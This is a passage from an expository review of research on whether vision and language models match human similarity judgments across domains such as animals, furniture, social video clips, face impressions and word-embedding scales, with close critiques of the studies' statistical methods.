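That order doesn't separate living things from made ones. The living domains range from 0.44 to 0.64, while the only two made domains are furniture at 0.29 and cars at 0.61. The living domains average slightly higher, at 0.52 against 0.45, but this gap depends on which made objects the researchers photographed. The folk-biology gradient would have looked strong if they had used only furniture, and it would have reversed if they had used only cars.

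The results for fruit and vegetables may not count against the gradient, because these are arguably kitchen categories, and people may compare a lemon and a lime by color or taste instead of by what kind of plant they come from. But setting them aside leaves animals as the only living domain in the study, and animals score just 0.03 higher than cars, with one hand-picked set of photographs for each.

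The reliability of people's own ratings doesn't follow the gradient here either, since it was highest for animals and cars and lowest for fruits and vegetables. Fruit ratings could be less reliable even if people took equal care over them and disagreed no more than they did about animals, because reliability is the share of the variance in the average ratings that comes from real differences between pairs rather than noise. Suppose noise has a variance of 0.5 in every domain. If the real similarities have a variance of 4.5 among animals and only 0.66 among fruits, the reliability is 4.5/5, or 0.90, for animals and 0.66/1.16, or about 0.57, for fruits. The animal photographs included both primates and sea creatures, which probably differ more from each other than any two fruits do.

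When a domain's members vary widely, the network can also score higher just by making coarse distinctions, such as monkey versus fish. Dividing by the ceiling doesn't correct for this. A fairer comparison would use domains whose members vary by similar amounts, which the 2018 study didn't do.

### Giving the network's numbers different weights

A network might contain the right information about furniture but give it too little influence on similarity. In the animal set, for example, people's ratings formed distinct clusters and a sensible family tree, while VGG's similarities showed neither. Peterson and colleagues tested whether they could recover this structure by giving each of the network's numbers its own weight. Their formula is

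S = FWFᵀ

Here F is a table with one row per photograph and one column for each of the network's numbers, and Fᵀ is the same table turned on its side. W holds one weight for each column, and S is the resulting table of similarities. For two photographs i and j, the formula multiplies their matching numbers, multiplies each product by its weight, and adds everything up:

s(i, j) = w₁ f(i, 1) f(j, 1) + w₂ f(i, 2) f(j, 2) + …

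With every weight equal to 1, this is the ordinary inner product. In the invented example from earlier, the horse is at (4, 3), the zebra at (3, 4) and the cow at (10, 0), so the ordinary inner product is 40 for horse and cow and 24 for horse and zebra. If the first number gets a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 2, horse and cow drop to 0.5 × 40 = 20, while horse and zebra rise to 0.5 × 12 + 2 × 12 = 30. The horse is now closer to the zebra than to the cow, although the vectors are unchanged.

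VGG has 4,096 such numbers, so there are 4,096 weights to learn from 7,140 human ratings. A model with that many weights can fit the noise in the ratings. The researchers therefore used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and tested the weights on pairs left out of the fitting. This test is still lenient, because each photograph appears in 119 pairs, and about 99 of those would typically be in the training data. A stricter version left out whole photographs, so the weights were tested on pictures that had not been used to fit them.

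| Domain | R² on new pairs | R² on new photographs | Share of ceiling, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Various | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Automobiles | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Fruits | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Vegetables | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Furniture | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The stricter test still shows a gain in every domain. Furniture gains the most proportionally, with its share of ceiling rising from 0.29 to 0.54, nearly level with vegetables. Much of furniture's poor raw score therefore came from how the network weighted its information, not from a lack of it. Animals' lead over cars also grows from 0.03 to 0.12, which is the study's best evidence for the gradient. However, cars still score higher than both fruits and vegetables.

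The researchers also tested whether the new weights captured something that people use. They applied the weights to 120 new photographs per domain and divided each set into two, three or four groups of similar pictures. They then had 1,440 people learn the groups by trial and error. Overall, people learned groups built from the reweighted similarities more easily than groups built from the raw ones. Among the animals, the reweighted version no longer grouped primates with four-legged animals.

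### Do the weights carry over from one domain to another?

Weights learned on cars worked better for animals than weights learned on fruits or vegetables. Car weights gave an R² of 0.36 for animals, compared with 0.30 for vegetable weights and 0.14 for fruit weights. This suggests that living things don't share a common basis of similarity, since the fruit and vegetable weights should then have worked better than the car weights. Weights also transferred poorly from one kind of made object to another. Furniture weights gave an R² of only 0.10 for cars, while fruit weights gave 0.25.

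All of these scores are lower than VGG's scores without reweighting. Peterson and colleagues suggest that each domain covers too little of the space of possible images to determine more than a few weights. That seems right, and it makes the test weak. Living things could still have something in common in the network despite the failure to transfer, but the transfer scores show no sign of a split between living and made things.

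The paper also describes a test in which weights learned on five domains were used to predict the sixth. The scores were 0.53 for animals, 0.57 for cars, 0.59 for the mixed set, 0.62 for furniture, and 0.63 for both fruits and vegetables. Taken at face value, these scores would nearly reverse the gradient, with animals at the bottom.

These figures probably don't measure what they appear to. The 0.63 for fruits is higher than both the reliability of the fruit ratings and the 0.53 that the network reached when it learned from fruit ratings directly. It would be very strange if weights learned from chairs and animals predicted fruit ratings better than weights learned from fruit ratings.

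The scores make more sense as a measure of how well the weights fit the five remaining domains. Weights fitted to all six domains together reached about 0.60. Dropping animals, the easiest domain, would lower that figure, and dropping a hard domain such as fruits would raise it. The scores follow this pattern, with the lowest for animals, the next lowest for cars and the highest for the two plant domains. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't describe the test this way. Even so, the numbers are too odd to use as evidence for or against the gradient.

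### The categories that were missing

Image sets that cover a single domain can't show whether a network separates animals in general from objects. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, used 92 pictures of humans, other animals, natural objects and man-made objects on a plain gray background. Sixteen people each spent an hour arranging the pictures on a screen, placing similar things close together. The arrangements fell into those four groups, with an especially tight cluster of human faces. All but one participant reported sorting by category.

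The researchers then reweighted the layers of two networks, VGG-16 and the older AlexNet, to fit these arrangements, and tested the weights on pictures left out of the fitting. They had criticized an earlier paper by Peterson's team for leaving out only pairs of pictures. AlexNet's last layer showed all four groups, but VGG-16's showed only humans and natural objects, with no clear cluster for nonhuman animals or man-made objects. VGG-16 is much better than AlexNet at naming what is in a photograph, but it was no better at predicting which things people find alike.

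Other volunteers had described the same pictures in words. Some of the words named visible features such as "eye" or "red", and others named categories such as "face" or "animal". A model built from the category words predicted people's arrangements better than any layer of either network, and adding the networks' upper layers to it did not improve its predictions. The last layers did predict the arrangements better than most of the models built from visible features, so the networks seem to have captured what the objects look like but missed some information about their categories.

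Human category words predict the arrangements of people who say they sorted by category, which isn't very surprising, but the comparison identifies what the networks lacked. Broad, everyday words predicted the arrangements well, while very specific labels, such as "great dane", predicted almost nothing. VGG-16 was trained on more than a million photographs, many of them of animals, and still didn't group animals in a way that matched people. This is not what the gradient would lead one to expect, since animals supposedly form a group that anyone who looks will find.

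### Animals and food, crowns and rackets

*Human alignment of neural network representations* covers many more networks and kinds of object. It starts from a statistical model of people's odd-one-out choices on the 1,854 THINGS photographs. The model describes each object with 45 numbers, or dimensions, most of which have an obvious meaning, such as being an animal or a vehicle. The researchers assigned each triplet of objects to the dimension that best explained why people kept two of them together. For instance, if people picked the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, the triplet would count toward an animal dimension.

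They used only the triplets in which this statistical model predicted the human choice correctly. A perfect network could therefore score 100% on every dimension, so the ceilings are equal. However, the test leaves out the cases where people are hardest to predict, and some dimensions may have more of those than others.

Networks represented animals and food well but did badly on royal objects and sports objects, especially if they had learned only from ImageNet. They had no comparable trouble with vehicles and tools, which are also made objects. A crown and a throne look nothing alike, and neither do a tennis racket and a swimming cap. People group these objects by what they know about monarchies and sports. These dimensions are therefore about as close as a set of object photographs comes to a social category, and the networks' trouble with them fits the lower end of the gradient better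 than it fits a general weakness on artifacts.

Animals might instead score well simply because the distinction between animals and other things comes up so often when people judge similarity. The 45 dimensions are numbered by how much they matter for people's choices, and networks generally recover the more important ones better. The paper describes sports and royal objects as less important concepts. That may explain the result for sports, which is dimension 17, but it explains royal objects less well, since they are dimension 7 and rank above a vehicle dimension at number 10.

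The comparison between animals and vehicles also depends on the network. On one animal dimension, networks trained on ImageNet did worst and networks trained to match photographs with captions did well. On the vehicle dimension, some ImageNet networks did best and the caption-trained ones were among the worst. Those scores used the raw vectors. After the researchers learned a linear transformation from human choices (a more flexible version of the reweighting above), the caption-trained networks did best on almost every dimension, with their largest advantages on royal and sports objects.

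Networks can learn from captions that crowns go with thrones, but captions aren't the only source. A very large network trained on about three billion labeled photographs, without captions, did about as well as networks trained with them. Its labels covered some 30,000 classes, compared with ImageNet's usual 1,000, and perhaps a set that rich conveys some of the same social knowledge. In either case the knowledge comes from what people have written about the pictures, so it is poor evidence that the category is visible in the pictures themselves.

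Training data and the training objective strongly affected how often networks matched human choices overall, while network size and architecture had almost no effect. One architecture, ResNet-50, matched 45.8% of human choices after training with one objective and 52.8% after training with another. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the most any model could reach is about 67%. Accuracy at labeling ImageNet photographs was almost unrelated to agreement with people, with a correlation of 0.10. After the linear transformation, the caption-trained networks reached between 60% and 61.5%, whether they were trained on 400 million images or 6.6 billion, while the ImageNet networks stayed below 57%.

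On the triplets where people were most consistent, networks trained on ImageNet still chose differently from people about 10% to 30% of the time, so the remaining errors weren't limited to cases where people were unsure. The caption-trained networks made almost no errors on those triplets.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

A high score on animals doesn't show that a network groups animals the way people do. To examine what was behind the scores, Mahner and colleagues fitted the same kind of statistical model to people and to VGG-16, using 20 million odd-one-out choices simulated from the network's vectors. This gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Two experts, who didn't know the source of each dimension, judged whether it was mainly about appearance (such as "round" or "green"), meaning (such as "food"), or a mixture.

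The human dimensions mainly reflected meaning, while the network's mainly reflected appearance or a mixture of appearance and meaning. People and the network often made the same choice based on different dimensions, even though their tables of similarities correlated moderately overall (0.55). The difference was even greater when the researchers worked out which dimensions had decided individual choices.

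The network had a dimension that looked very much like "animal" and correlated strongly with the human one, but some animals scored very low on it, while cages and wire mesh scored high. This is probably because photographs of animals often contain cages, so a network that learns which patterns go with animal labels may learn bars as well as fur. The human dimension covered animals consistently, including those the network's dimension left out.

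If networks rely mostly on appearance, they should match people best where things that look alike are also the same kind of thing. This would help to explain why they match people so well on cars. Car features tend to occur together, as Boster argued the features of living things do. A pickup truck has an open bed, high wheels and a boxy cab, and a sports car has none of these. The features of furniture vary more, since a chair can be made of steel, wicker or plastic. The explanation fits the animals, cars and furniture in the 2018 study, but nobody has measured how reliably features occur together in those photographs. Fruits fit it less well, because a banana's shape, color and skin go together very reliably, which should make the match close.

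The appearance bias was smaller in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, but it didn't disappear.

### Networks trained on human judgments

Because agreement depends so much on training, an obvious next step is to train networks on human similarity judgments directly. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* describes a method for doing this called AligNet. People can't judge enough triplets to train a large network, so the method uses a stand-in for them:

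1. The researchers took a caption-trained network and fitted a linear transformation to the human choices in THINGS. Its agreement with those choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, not far below the human ceiling of 66.7%.
2. They used this "teacher" to divide the ImageNet photographs into clusters, and drew ten million triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
3. The teacher supplied a probability for each possible answer, so that close calls stayed close calls.
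4. They then trained other networks to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

Before the training, one of these networks placed lizards near some plants and fruits, apparently because of their texture, color or background. After the training, it placed lizards closer to other animals.

The paper tests the results on a new set of human judgments with three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets contain pictures from three categories, fine triplets contain three pictures from one category, and boundary triplets contain two pictures from one category and one from another. ViT-L is a classifier trained on ImageNet, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 Google model that handles images and text.

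| | Coarse | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |
| ViT-L before AligNet | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| ViT-L after AligNet | 68.6% | 59.5% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |

The top row compares each person with the majority of the other people who saw the same triplet. A network can score higher than this by predicting the majority more reliably than a typical person does, so the row isn't an upper limit.

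Before the extra training, ViT-L was excellent at spotting that two pictures belonged to the same category, but when all three pictures came from different categories, its choices were barely better than guessing. Its original training explains this fairly well. A classifier is rewarded for labeling a lizard, a dog and a cabbage correctly, and gets nothing extra for placing the lizard nearer to the dog than to the cabbage. So a network can learn a thousand categories from photographs, many of them kinds of animal, without learning how people think those categories are related. Training on human judgments supplied most of what was missing, which counts against the idea that any learner could find the broad groupings in the images alone.

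These triplets mix living things with objects, so they don't show which domain benefits more. The researchers also tested the networks on the six sets of photographs from 2018. On the mixed set, every network improved greatly, from correlations between 0.09 and 0.48 to between 0.66 and 0.71. The average correlation over the five single-domain sets rose much less, reaching only 0.52 for the best network. The square roots of VGG's raw R² values from 2018 average about 0.59, though this is a rough comparison because the newer correlations use ranks and the older ones use the ratings themselves. Still, there is no sign that newer networks have solved the problem of judging similarity within a domain.

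AligNet raised agreement on animals and automobiles but made no apparent difference on fruits, vegetables or furniture. The categories divided the same way in the raw scores from 2018. Noise in the human ratings can't fully explain this pattern. Even with a reliability of 0.57 for the fruit ratings, a model could reach a correlation of about 0.75, so there should have been room to improve.

The researchers suspect that the human judgments used for training contained more animals and vehicles than fruits, vegetables and furniture. If so, the division reflects the mix of training judgments and has little to do with whether a concept is natural or made. Collecting a few hundred thousand more judgments about chairs and vegetables would be a good test. If models then matched people as well on furniture as on cars but still did worse on vegetables, that would be further evidence against the idea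 that they match people better on natural things than on made ones.

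## How well do vision models match people on social scenes and faces?

Photographs of crowns and rackets show little of the social world because nobody in them is doing anything, so short videos of people and pictures of faces are a better test. On videos, vision models predict people's ratings of how large a scene is much better than their ratings of whether two people are acting together, which fits the folk-biology gradient. But networks also predict fairly well how trustworthy or dominant a stranger looks to people, which is both a social and an evaluative judgment.

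### Eight ratings of the same clips

Physical and social features are easier to compare when the same people rate both in the same clips. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) used 250 three-second videos of everyday social actions. At least ten people rated each clip on each of eight features, from the size of the scene to how pleasant and how intense the action was.

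The researchers tested 348 image networks and 8 video networks. They fitted a regression from each network's vectors to the average ratings of 200 clips, then used it to predict the ratings of the other 50. They also tested language models, which can't process video, on captions by 150 people who had watched clips and described the "actions and interactions" in a sentence. Each clip had at least five captions.

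The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual ratings for three models. CLIP, the caption-trained network from the object studies, had the highest average of any vision model, and DeiT3, an image classifier, was second. MiniLM, a small language model that used the captions, had the highest average overall.

| Feature | CLIP | DeiT3 | MiniLM (captions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
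| Distance between people | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| People facing each other | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Action directed at an object | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Communicating | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Acting jointly | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Pleasantness | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Intensity | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

Both vision models did better on the three features of physical layout than on communicating and acting jointly. The scores are imprecise because there were only 50 test clips. CLIP's 0.77 for scene size is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.63 and 0.86, and its 0.32 for acting jointly with one between about 0.04 and 0.55. Differences of 0.1 therefore mean very little, but the gap between the physical and social features is too big to dismiss. Disagreement among raters probably doesn't explain it either, since Garcia and colleagues describe agreement on the ratings as quite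 high. Many vision models reached the noise ceiling for features of the scene but fell short of it for social ones.

Pleasantness doesn't fit the gradient. It is the most evaluative of the eight features, yet CLIP predicted it better than it predicted the distance between people. The choice of clips may explain this. Crying is the most common action, with 21 clips, and another 27 show laughing or giggling. A network can distinguish a crying baby from a laughing one without much information about human relationships.

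The language model worked from captions by people who had already watched the clips and put the social information into words, so its higher scores on communicating and acting jointly don't show that it is better at perceiving social interactions. A caption that describes two women talking nearly states the answer. For most ratings, shuffling the words in the captions made no significant difference, so much of the information seems to come from individual words. Even with the captions, most language models fell short of human agreement, which is more surprising than the higher scores.

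The vision models' architecture, size and training objective made little difference to their scores. Training with captions didn't help on average, although it had helped a lot with crowns and rackets. Video networks predicted communicating, pleasantness and intensity better than image networks, which makes sense because these unfold over time.

### Which clips belong together?

Similarity judgments test the whole arrangement of a network's vectors. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik collected 49,484 odd-one-out choices from 245 people for the same 250 clips. They told participants to focus on what the people in the clips were doing.

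The researchers again kept 50 clips for testing and compared the human and model tables with a squared Spearman correlation, which they report as R². The best caption model scored 0.134, CLIP 0.127, and the best video network, X3D-M, 0.124. V-JEPA 2, which learned from about a million hours of video by predicting missing parts, scored only 0.087, and a smaller version of its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, scored 0.058.

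No vision network beat the best caption model, but the caption model's lead was tiny. The caption model matched people's choices on 259 of the 368 test triplets, and X3D-M matched them on 252. The caption model was also the best of 22 models. The median scores for caption models and video networks were nearly the same, at about 0.09. Garcia and Isik's *A Large-Scale Study of Social Scene Judgments* (2025), an earlier analysis of the 200 training clips, had far more data and found a wider gap, with 0.170 for captions, 0.134 for images and 0.127 for video. That makes the caption advantage more believable.

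The human data are noisy, so all of these scores are better than they look. The 368 test choices cover 637 pairs of clips, and each choice involves three pairs, so the average pair appears fewer than two times. For many pairs, the human "similarity" is one person's yes or no. Garcia and Isik estimate the noise ceiling at an R² of 0.213.

The ceiling of 0.213 is probably too low. The researchers calculated it by squaring the corrected correlation between two halves of the human data, which is about 0.46. But that correlation is a reliability, so a perfect model's correlation with the data could reach its square root, 0.68, and its R² could reach 0.46. The true ceiling for the whole test is likely somewhat below 0.46, because the researchers estimated the ceiling only from pairs with at least two judgments, while the models also had to predict pairs with one. Even so, the best caption model's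 score of 0.134 would be much further from the true ceiling than from 0.213.

The participants came from an American university's research platform and were 19.5 years old on average. People this similar should agree more than a random sample of people would, so sparse data probably explains much of the low ceiling. A high score means that a model matches American students, and nobody has checked whether farmers in Guatemala would group these clips the same way.

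It isn't clear how much of this similarity is social. In the earlier analysis, the single rating that best predicted people's choices was how intimate the interaction was, but further checks suggested that this mostly reflected whether the clip showed children. The difference between a child and an adult is largely biological. Other choices may have depended on the activity, since the clips include 18 of drumming, 18 of brushing and 11 of fishing. Recognizing a child or an activity is not much like deciding whether two people are friends or colleagues.

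### Training video models on human choices

Garcia and Isik then trained several networks on people's choices about the 200 training clips, using a two-part training objective and changing less than 2% of each network's weights.

The first part works on one triplet at a time. Suppose people kept clips A and B together and rejected C. If d is the distance between two clips, defined as 1 minus their cosine, the penalty is

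max(0, d(A, B) − d(A, C) + 0.2)

If B is 0.5 from A and C is 0.6 from A, the order is right but the penalty is still 0.1, because C must be at least 0.2 further from A than B is. The penalty disappears once C is at least 0.7 from A.

This rule does not cover how clips from different triplets relate to each other, so the second part takes 24 clips at a time and rewards the network when its distances between pairs correlate with those derived from human choices. This uses representational similarity analysis as a training objective. The weight on this part rises during training, so the network first learns individual choices and then the overall arrangement.

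| Network | R² before | R² after |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.087 | 0.172 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.058 | 0.165 |
| TimeSformer | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| CLIP | 0.127 | 0.156 |
| VideoMAE | 0.087 | 0.124 |

Every network improved, and all but VideoMAE overtook the best caption model. When the researchers resampled the test pairs for V-JEPA 2.1, the gain was between 0.065 and 0.173 in 95% of the samples, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for using both parts of the objective is weaker. V-JEPA 2.1 reached 0.165 with both parts, 0.158 with triplets alone and 0.131 with the whole-table part alone, and there is too little data to tell 0.158 from 0.165.

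Garcia and Isik tested whether the networks had simply learned what a caption would say. They trained V-JEPA 2.1 in the same way but replaced the human choices with choices computed from the captions. This raised its score from 0.058 to 0.123, about 60% of the improvement that human choices produced. They conclude that the transfer of caption information can't explain their results. That is right for the full gain, but information that people put into a one-sentence description accounts for a good part of it. The rest came from something people respond to but don't write down.

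One test used animations from PHASE, in which two colored shapes without faces or bodies help, chase or hinder each other in a flat world with walls and objects. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to V-JEPA 2.1's vectors for 400 animations, then used it to label 100 new ones as friendly, neutral or hostile. It got 55% right with the original network and 81% with the one trained on human choices, compared with average human agreement of about 83%. The improvement suggests that training on clips of real people made some general information about interactions easier to extract, and that this information doesn't depend on cues such as a smile or a nursery. It doesn't show that the network could recognize hostility unaided, because the classifier learned from labeled animations.

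### The missing third dimension

In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) propose that vision models lack usable information about where people are in three-dimensional space and which way they face. Depth matters because two people can appear side by side in a picture even when one stands several meters behind the other.

They used software to estimate 45 points on each person's body, such as joints and parts of the face and hands. Each point has three coordinates, so a clip of two people gives 270 numbers. They used these numbers to predict the same kind of ratings as before for the 224 clips in which the software tracked both people, and compared the results with those of 351 vision networks.

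| Rating | Lead of body points over the average network | Share of networks beaten | Average gain from adding pose to a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.06 | 93% | 0.06 |
| Distance between people | 0.05 | 74% | 0.08 |
| People facing each other | 0.25 | 99% | 0.29 |
| Communicating | 0.07 | 76% | 0.15 |
| Physical interaction | 0.27 | 98% | 0.08 |

The first and last columns are differences in correlation. With just 47 test clips, only the lead on facing was statistically significant. CLIP also beat the average network by a wide margin on facing, so the problem is worse for some networks than for others.

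Qin and Isik reduced the 270 numbers to 12, which give the position and facing direction of each of two people, and the correlations with the human ratings changed by only 0.03 on average. When they removed depth, the correlations fell by 0.29 on average. The last column of the table shows the gains from adding the 12 numbers to the networks' own vectors.

Networks whose vectors already carried more of this pose information also tended to match people better. Across the networks, the correlation was 0.66 for facing and 0.52 for communicating, but zero for the size of the scene. This is consistent with pose mattering specifically for judging interactions, although networks that encode pose well may also be better in other ways.

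"Missing" may be too strong a word, because the main pose program's internal vectors predicted all the ratings worse than the average vision network did, even though that program can produce body positions (a second program corrected its depth estimates). The information must be in the vectors in some form, but apparently not one that a simple regression can extract from fewer than 200 clips.

These results weaken the case that networks score poorly on social tasks because of the nature of social concepts. How far apart two people stand and whether they face each other are measurable physical facts. If 12 numbers describing such facts improve a network's predictions of who is communicating, then the network did poorly partly because its training hadn't made this physical information easy to use. Other factors must matter too. Qin and Isik averaged the positions over each clip, which discards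 movement, and they expect judgments about motives and intentions to need further processing.

### First impressions of faces

Networks do surprisingly well on faces. In *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) collected more than a million ratings of 1,004 realistic computer-generated faces on 34 attributes, including age, trustworthiness, dominance and how smart the person looked. At least 30 people rated each face on each attribute. The program that made the faces represents each one with 512 numbers, and the researchers used a regression on those numbers to predict the average ratings of faces left out of the fitting. Most attributes had an R² between just above 0.5 and almost 0.8. The exceptions were "typical", "familiar" and "gay".

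The team also tested whether the regression had picked up cues that affect people's judgments. They altered artificial faces and photographs of real people to raise or lower one attribute at a time, such as trustworthiness, and showed the altered images to about 1,000 new participants. Ratings moved in the intended direction in every experiment except the one meant to make real faces look more familiar.

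Peterson and colleagues conclude that their model's predictions approach human reliability. Like Garcia and Isik, however, they probably set the ceiling too low by squaring the correlation between two halves of the raters. If the halves correlate at 0.8, this method gives a ceiling of 0.64, but a perfect model could reach an R² of 0.89. The model is still good, but it probably leaves more to explain than the comparison implies.

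Trustworthiness and dominance are the traits that psychologists have studied most. *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023) gives the scores of an earlier network as an R² of 0.43 for trustworthiness and 0.51 for dominance, or correlations of about 0.66 and 0.71. For human agreement, *The Role of Gender in the Preconscious Processing of Facial Trustworthiness* reports a statistic called Kendall's W for 33 raters, which was 0.252 for trustworthiness and 0.188 for dominance. If m is the number of raters, the average rank correlation between two of them is

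r = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of the average over all 33.

| | Trustworthy | Dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier network's correlation with average ratings | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Correlation between two raters | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Reliability of the average of 33 raters | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The network and the 33 raters judged different faces, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, they help explain how networks can do well on judgments people disagree about so much. Two strangers barely agree on who looks dominant, but averaging 33 people's ratings cancels out most of the disagreement and leaves a stable pattern, which the networks predict. The networks may be much worse at predicting an individual's ratings, and *Face evaluation* calls for models of individual participants because complex judgments depend so much on who is judging.

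In *Learning to see people like people* (2017), a network's predictions of 40 social attributes correlated with average ratings better than people's ratings correlated with each other. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an average is easier to predict than one person's ratings. If two people's ratings of an attribute correlate at 0.3, each person's ratings will correlate at about √0.3, or 0.55, with the average of a very large group, which has almost no noise. A network could therefore predict the average no better than one ordinary person does and still score well above 0.3.

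Messer and Fausser (2019), in *Predicting Social Perception from Faces*, report about 90% accuracy for impressions of warmth and 80% for competence. These figures are hard to compare with correlations, because accuracy depends on where the researchers draw the line between warm and cold faces and how many faces fall on each side. *Face dissimilarity judgments* examined how different two faces look to people, rather than how each face rates on a trait. A statistical model of how face shape and texture vary between people predicted these judgments about as well as the best deep networks did, which suggests that people's sense of facial similarity follows the real variation among faces quite closely.

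### Do the predictions carry over to new faces?

A network's vectors can contain useful information about people's impressions of faces even if the network wasn't trained on impressions. In *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021) used one network trained to recognize individuals and another trained to recognize objects. They fitted regressions from each network's vectors to ratings of 183 portraits, then tested the regressions on other collections with different raters. The average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.55 for the identity network, 0.43 for the object network, and 0.38 for thirty measurements of facial geometry, such as eye size and chin length.

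The networks' predictions were less accurate for some kinds of pictures. The identity network couldn't predict dominance in everyday photographs from Facebook, where expression, lighting and angle vary. When the researchers removed color and hair from portraits or evened out the brightness, the object network's correlations dropped by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.05 for the identity network. A method developed on artificial faces can do even worse. *Tracking historical changes in perceived trustworthiness in Western Europe* describes an algorithm built on computer avatars. Its results for real faces correlated with people's ratings at just 0.22 for trustworthiness and 0.16 for dominance.

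Keles and colleagues also found that a regression fitted to one trait often predicted others. In one collection, the regression for trustworthiness was better at predicting how feminine or criminal a face looked than how trustworthy it looked. People's own ratings also overlap. Peterson and colleagues found a correlation of −0.81 between trustworthiness and dominance, so a network that captured only one of them would appear to predict both. High scores on ten face traits may therefore reflect only two or three broad impressions, some of which could be as simple as whether the person is smiling or looks male.

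### Looking trustworthy and being trustworthy

All of these scores measure agreement with people's impressions, which can be widely shared and still wrong. When Peterson and colleagues altered faces to look smarter, the faces sometimes gained glasses. A network that gives people with glasses a higher "smart" score matches the raters' impressions but hasn't learned anything about who is smart. *Predicting First Impressions with Deep Learning* (2016) also treats IQ as a social attribute that people read into a face.

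Testing whether a network judges faces accurately requires a fact about the person. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, for instance, has data on the actual ideology of 3,233 Danish candidates for local office. The paper holds that ordinary people can judge some traits from faces with a degree of accuracy and that deep learning does better. Keles and colleagues, however, regard most such judgments as invalid or of unknown validity. Whoever is right, matching people's judgments can conflict with being accurate. If voters wrongly think that stern faces are conservative, a network has to copy their mistake to agree with them.

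The choice of raters matters more for judgments of faces than for questions with a checkable answer. About 71% of the people who rated the faces for Peterson and colleagues were White, and nearly all the rest of the design depended on their ratings. Chicago Booth's *Looking for a Trustworthy Face?* notes that these mostly White participants found faces with whiter complexions more familiar. People in Lagos or Seoul would presumably find different faces familiar. Other judgments may not vary this way. *No evidence for an other-race effect in dominance and trustworthy judgements* found that Asian and White participants judged dominance and trustworthiness consistently, with no sign that they were more reliable for faces of their own race. But consistency within each group doesn't guarantee that the groups agree.

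The choice of faces can also create gaps between models and people. Peterson and colleagues' model fell further short of human reliability when predicting ratings of how Black a face looked than it did for most attributes. They think the main reason is probably that the face generator had produced too few Black faces. A more balanced set of faces might close much of the gap, so this result may not show that networks are bad at social categories such as race.

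## Do language models match people better on animals than on occupations, names and politicians?

Language models do not generally match people better on animals than on occupations or first names. GloVe, an older model that represents each word as 300 numbers, matched people's similarity judgments worst on birds and best on vehicles, with professions in between. It also predicted people's ratings of first names better than their ratings of animals. The main experiment on politicians measures how much real and simulated people disagree among themselves, not how closely a model matches people.

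A text-only model's vectors for "horse" and "dentist" come from the words that people write around them. Feathers and beaks may make birds easy to group by eye, but they affect a text model only as far as people mention them. If the folk-biology gradient appeared in text models, it would therefore have to come from the way people write about animals and occupations.

### Placing words on a scale

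The cosine gives a single similarity for each pair of words, but people can compare things in several ways. A dolphin and an alligator are fairly similar in size and very different in how dangerous they are. Semantic projection gets a separate scale for each feature out of the same vectors. For size, it subtracts the vector for "small" from the vector for "large", which gives a direction running from small to large. An animal's score is how far its vector reaches in that direction:

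score(x) = x · (large − small) / ‖large − small‖

Suppose each word has two invented numbers, with "small" at (1, 1) and "large" at (4, 5). Subtracting "small" from "large" gives a size scale of (3, 4), which has length 5. If "camel" is at (3, 4), it scores (3 × 3 + 4 × 4)/5 = 5 for size. If "safe" is at (1, 4) and "dangerous" is at (5, 1), the danger scale is (4, −3), which also has length 5, and "camel" scores (3 × 4 − 4 × 3)/5 = 0 for danger.

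| Animal | Vector | Size | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (−1, 2) | 1 | −2 |
| Camel | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 |
| Tiger | (7, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Whale | (6, 8) | 10 | 0 |

By cosine similarity, the camel is identical to the whale (1.00) and less similar to the tiger (0.71). But on the size scale, the camel and the tiger have the same score, and the whale's is twice as high. Researchers test such a scale by correlating its scores with people's ratings of the same animals.

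### Nine categories and 17 features

*Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to animals, clothing, professions, first names, sports, weather, mythological creatures, world cities and US states. The researchers used GloVe vectors learned from about 42 billion words of web text. They defined each end of a scale with three words, such as "large", "big" and "huge", and averaged the nine possible differences between the word vectors at one end and those at the other.

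"Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features from word embeddings" tested 52 pairings of a category with one of 17 features, such as animals by size or professions by wealth. It scored each item by projecting its word vector onto a line between opposites, such as "small" and "large". For each pairing, 25 Americans also rated every item on a slider from 0 to 100. The median correlation between the projections and the average ratings was 0.47. First names by gender had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The lowest were for cities by cost (−0.15) and professions by whether the work is indoors or outdoors (−0.12).

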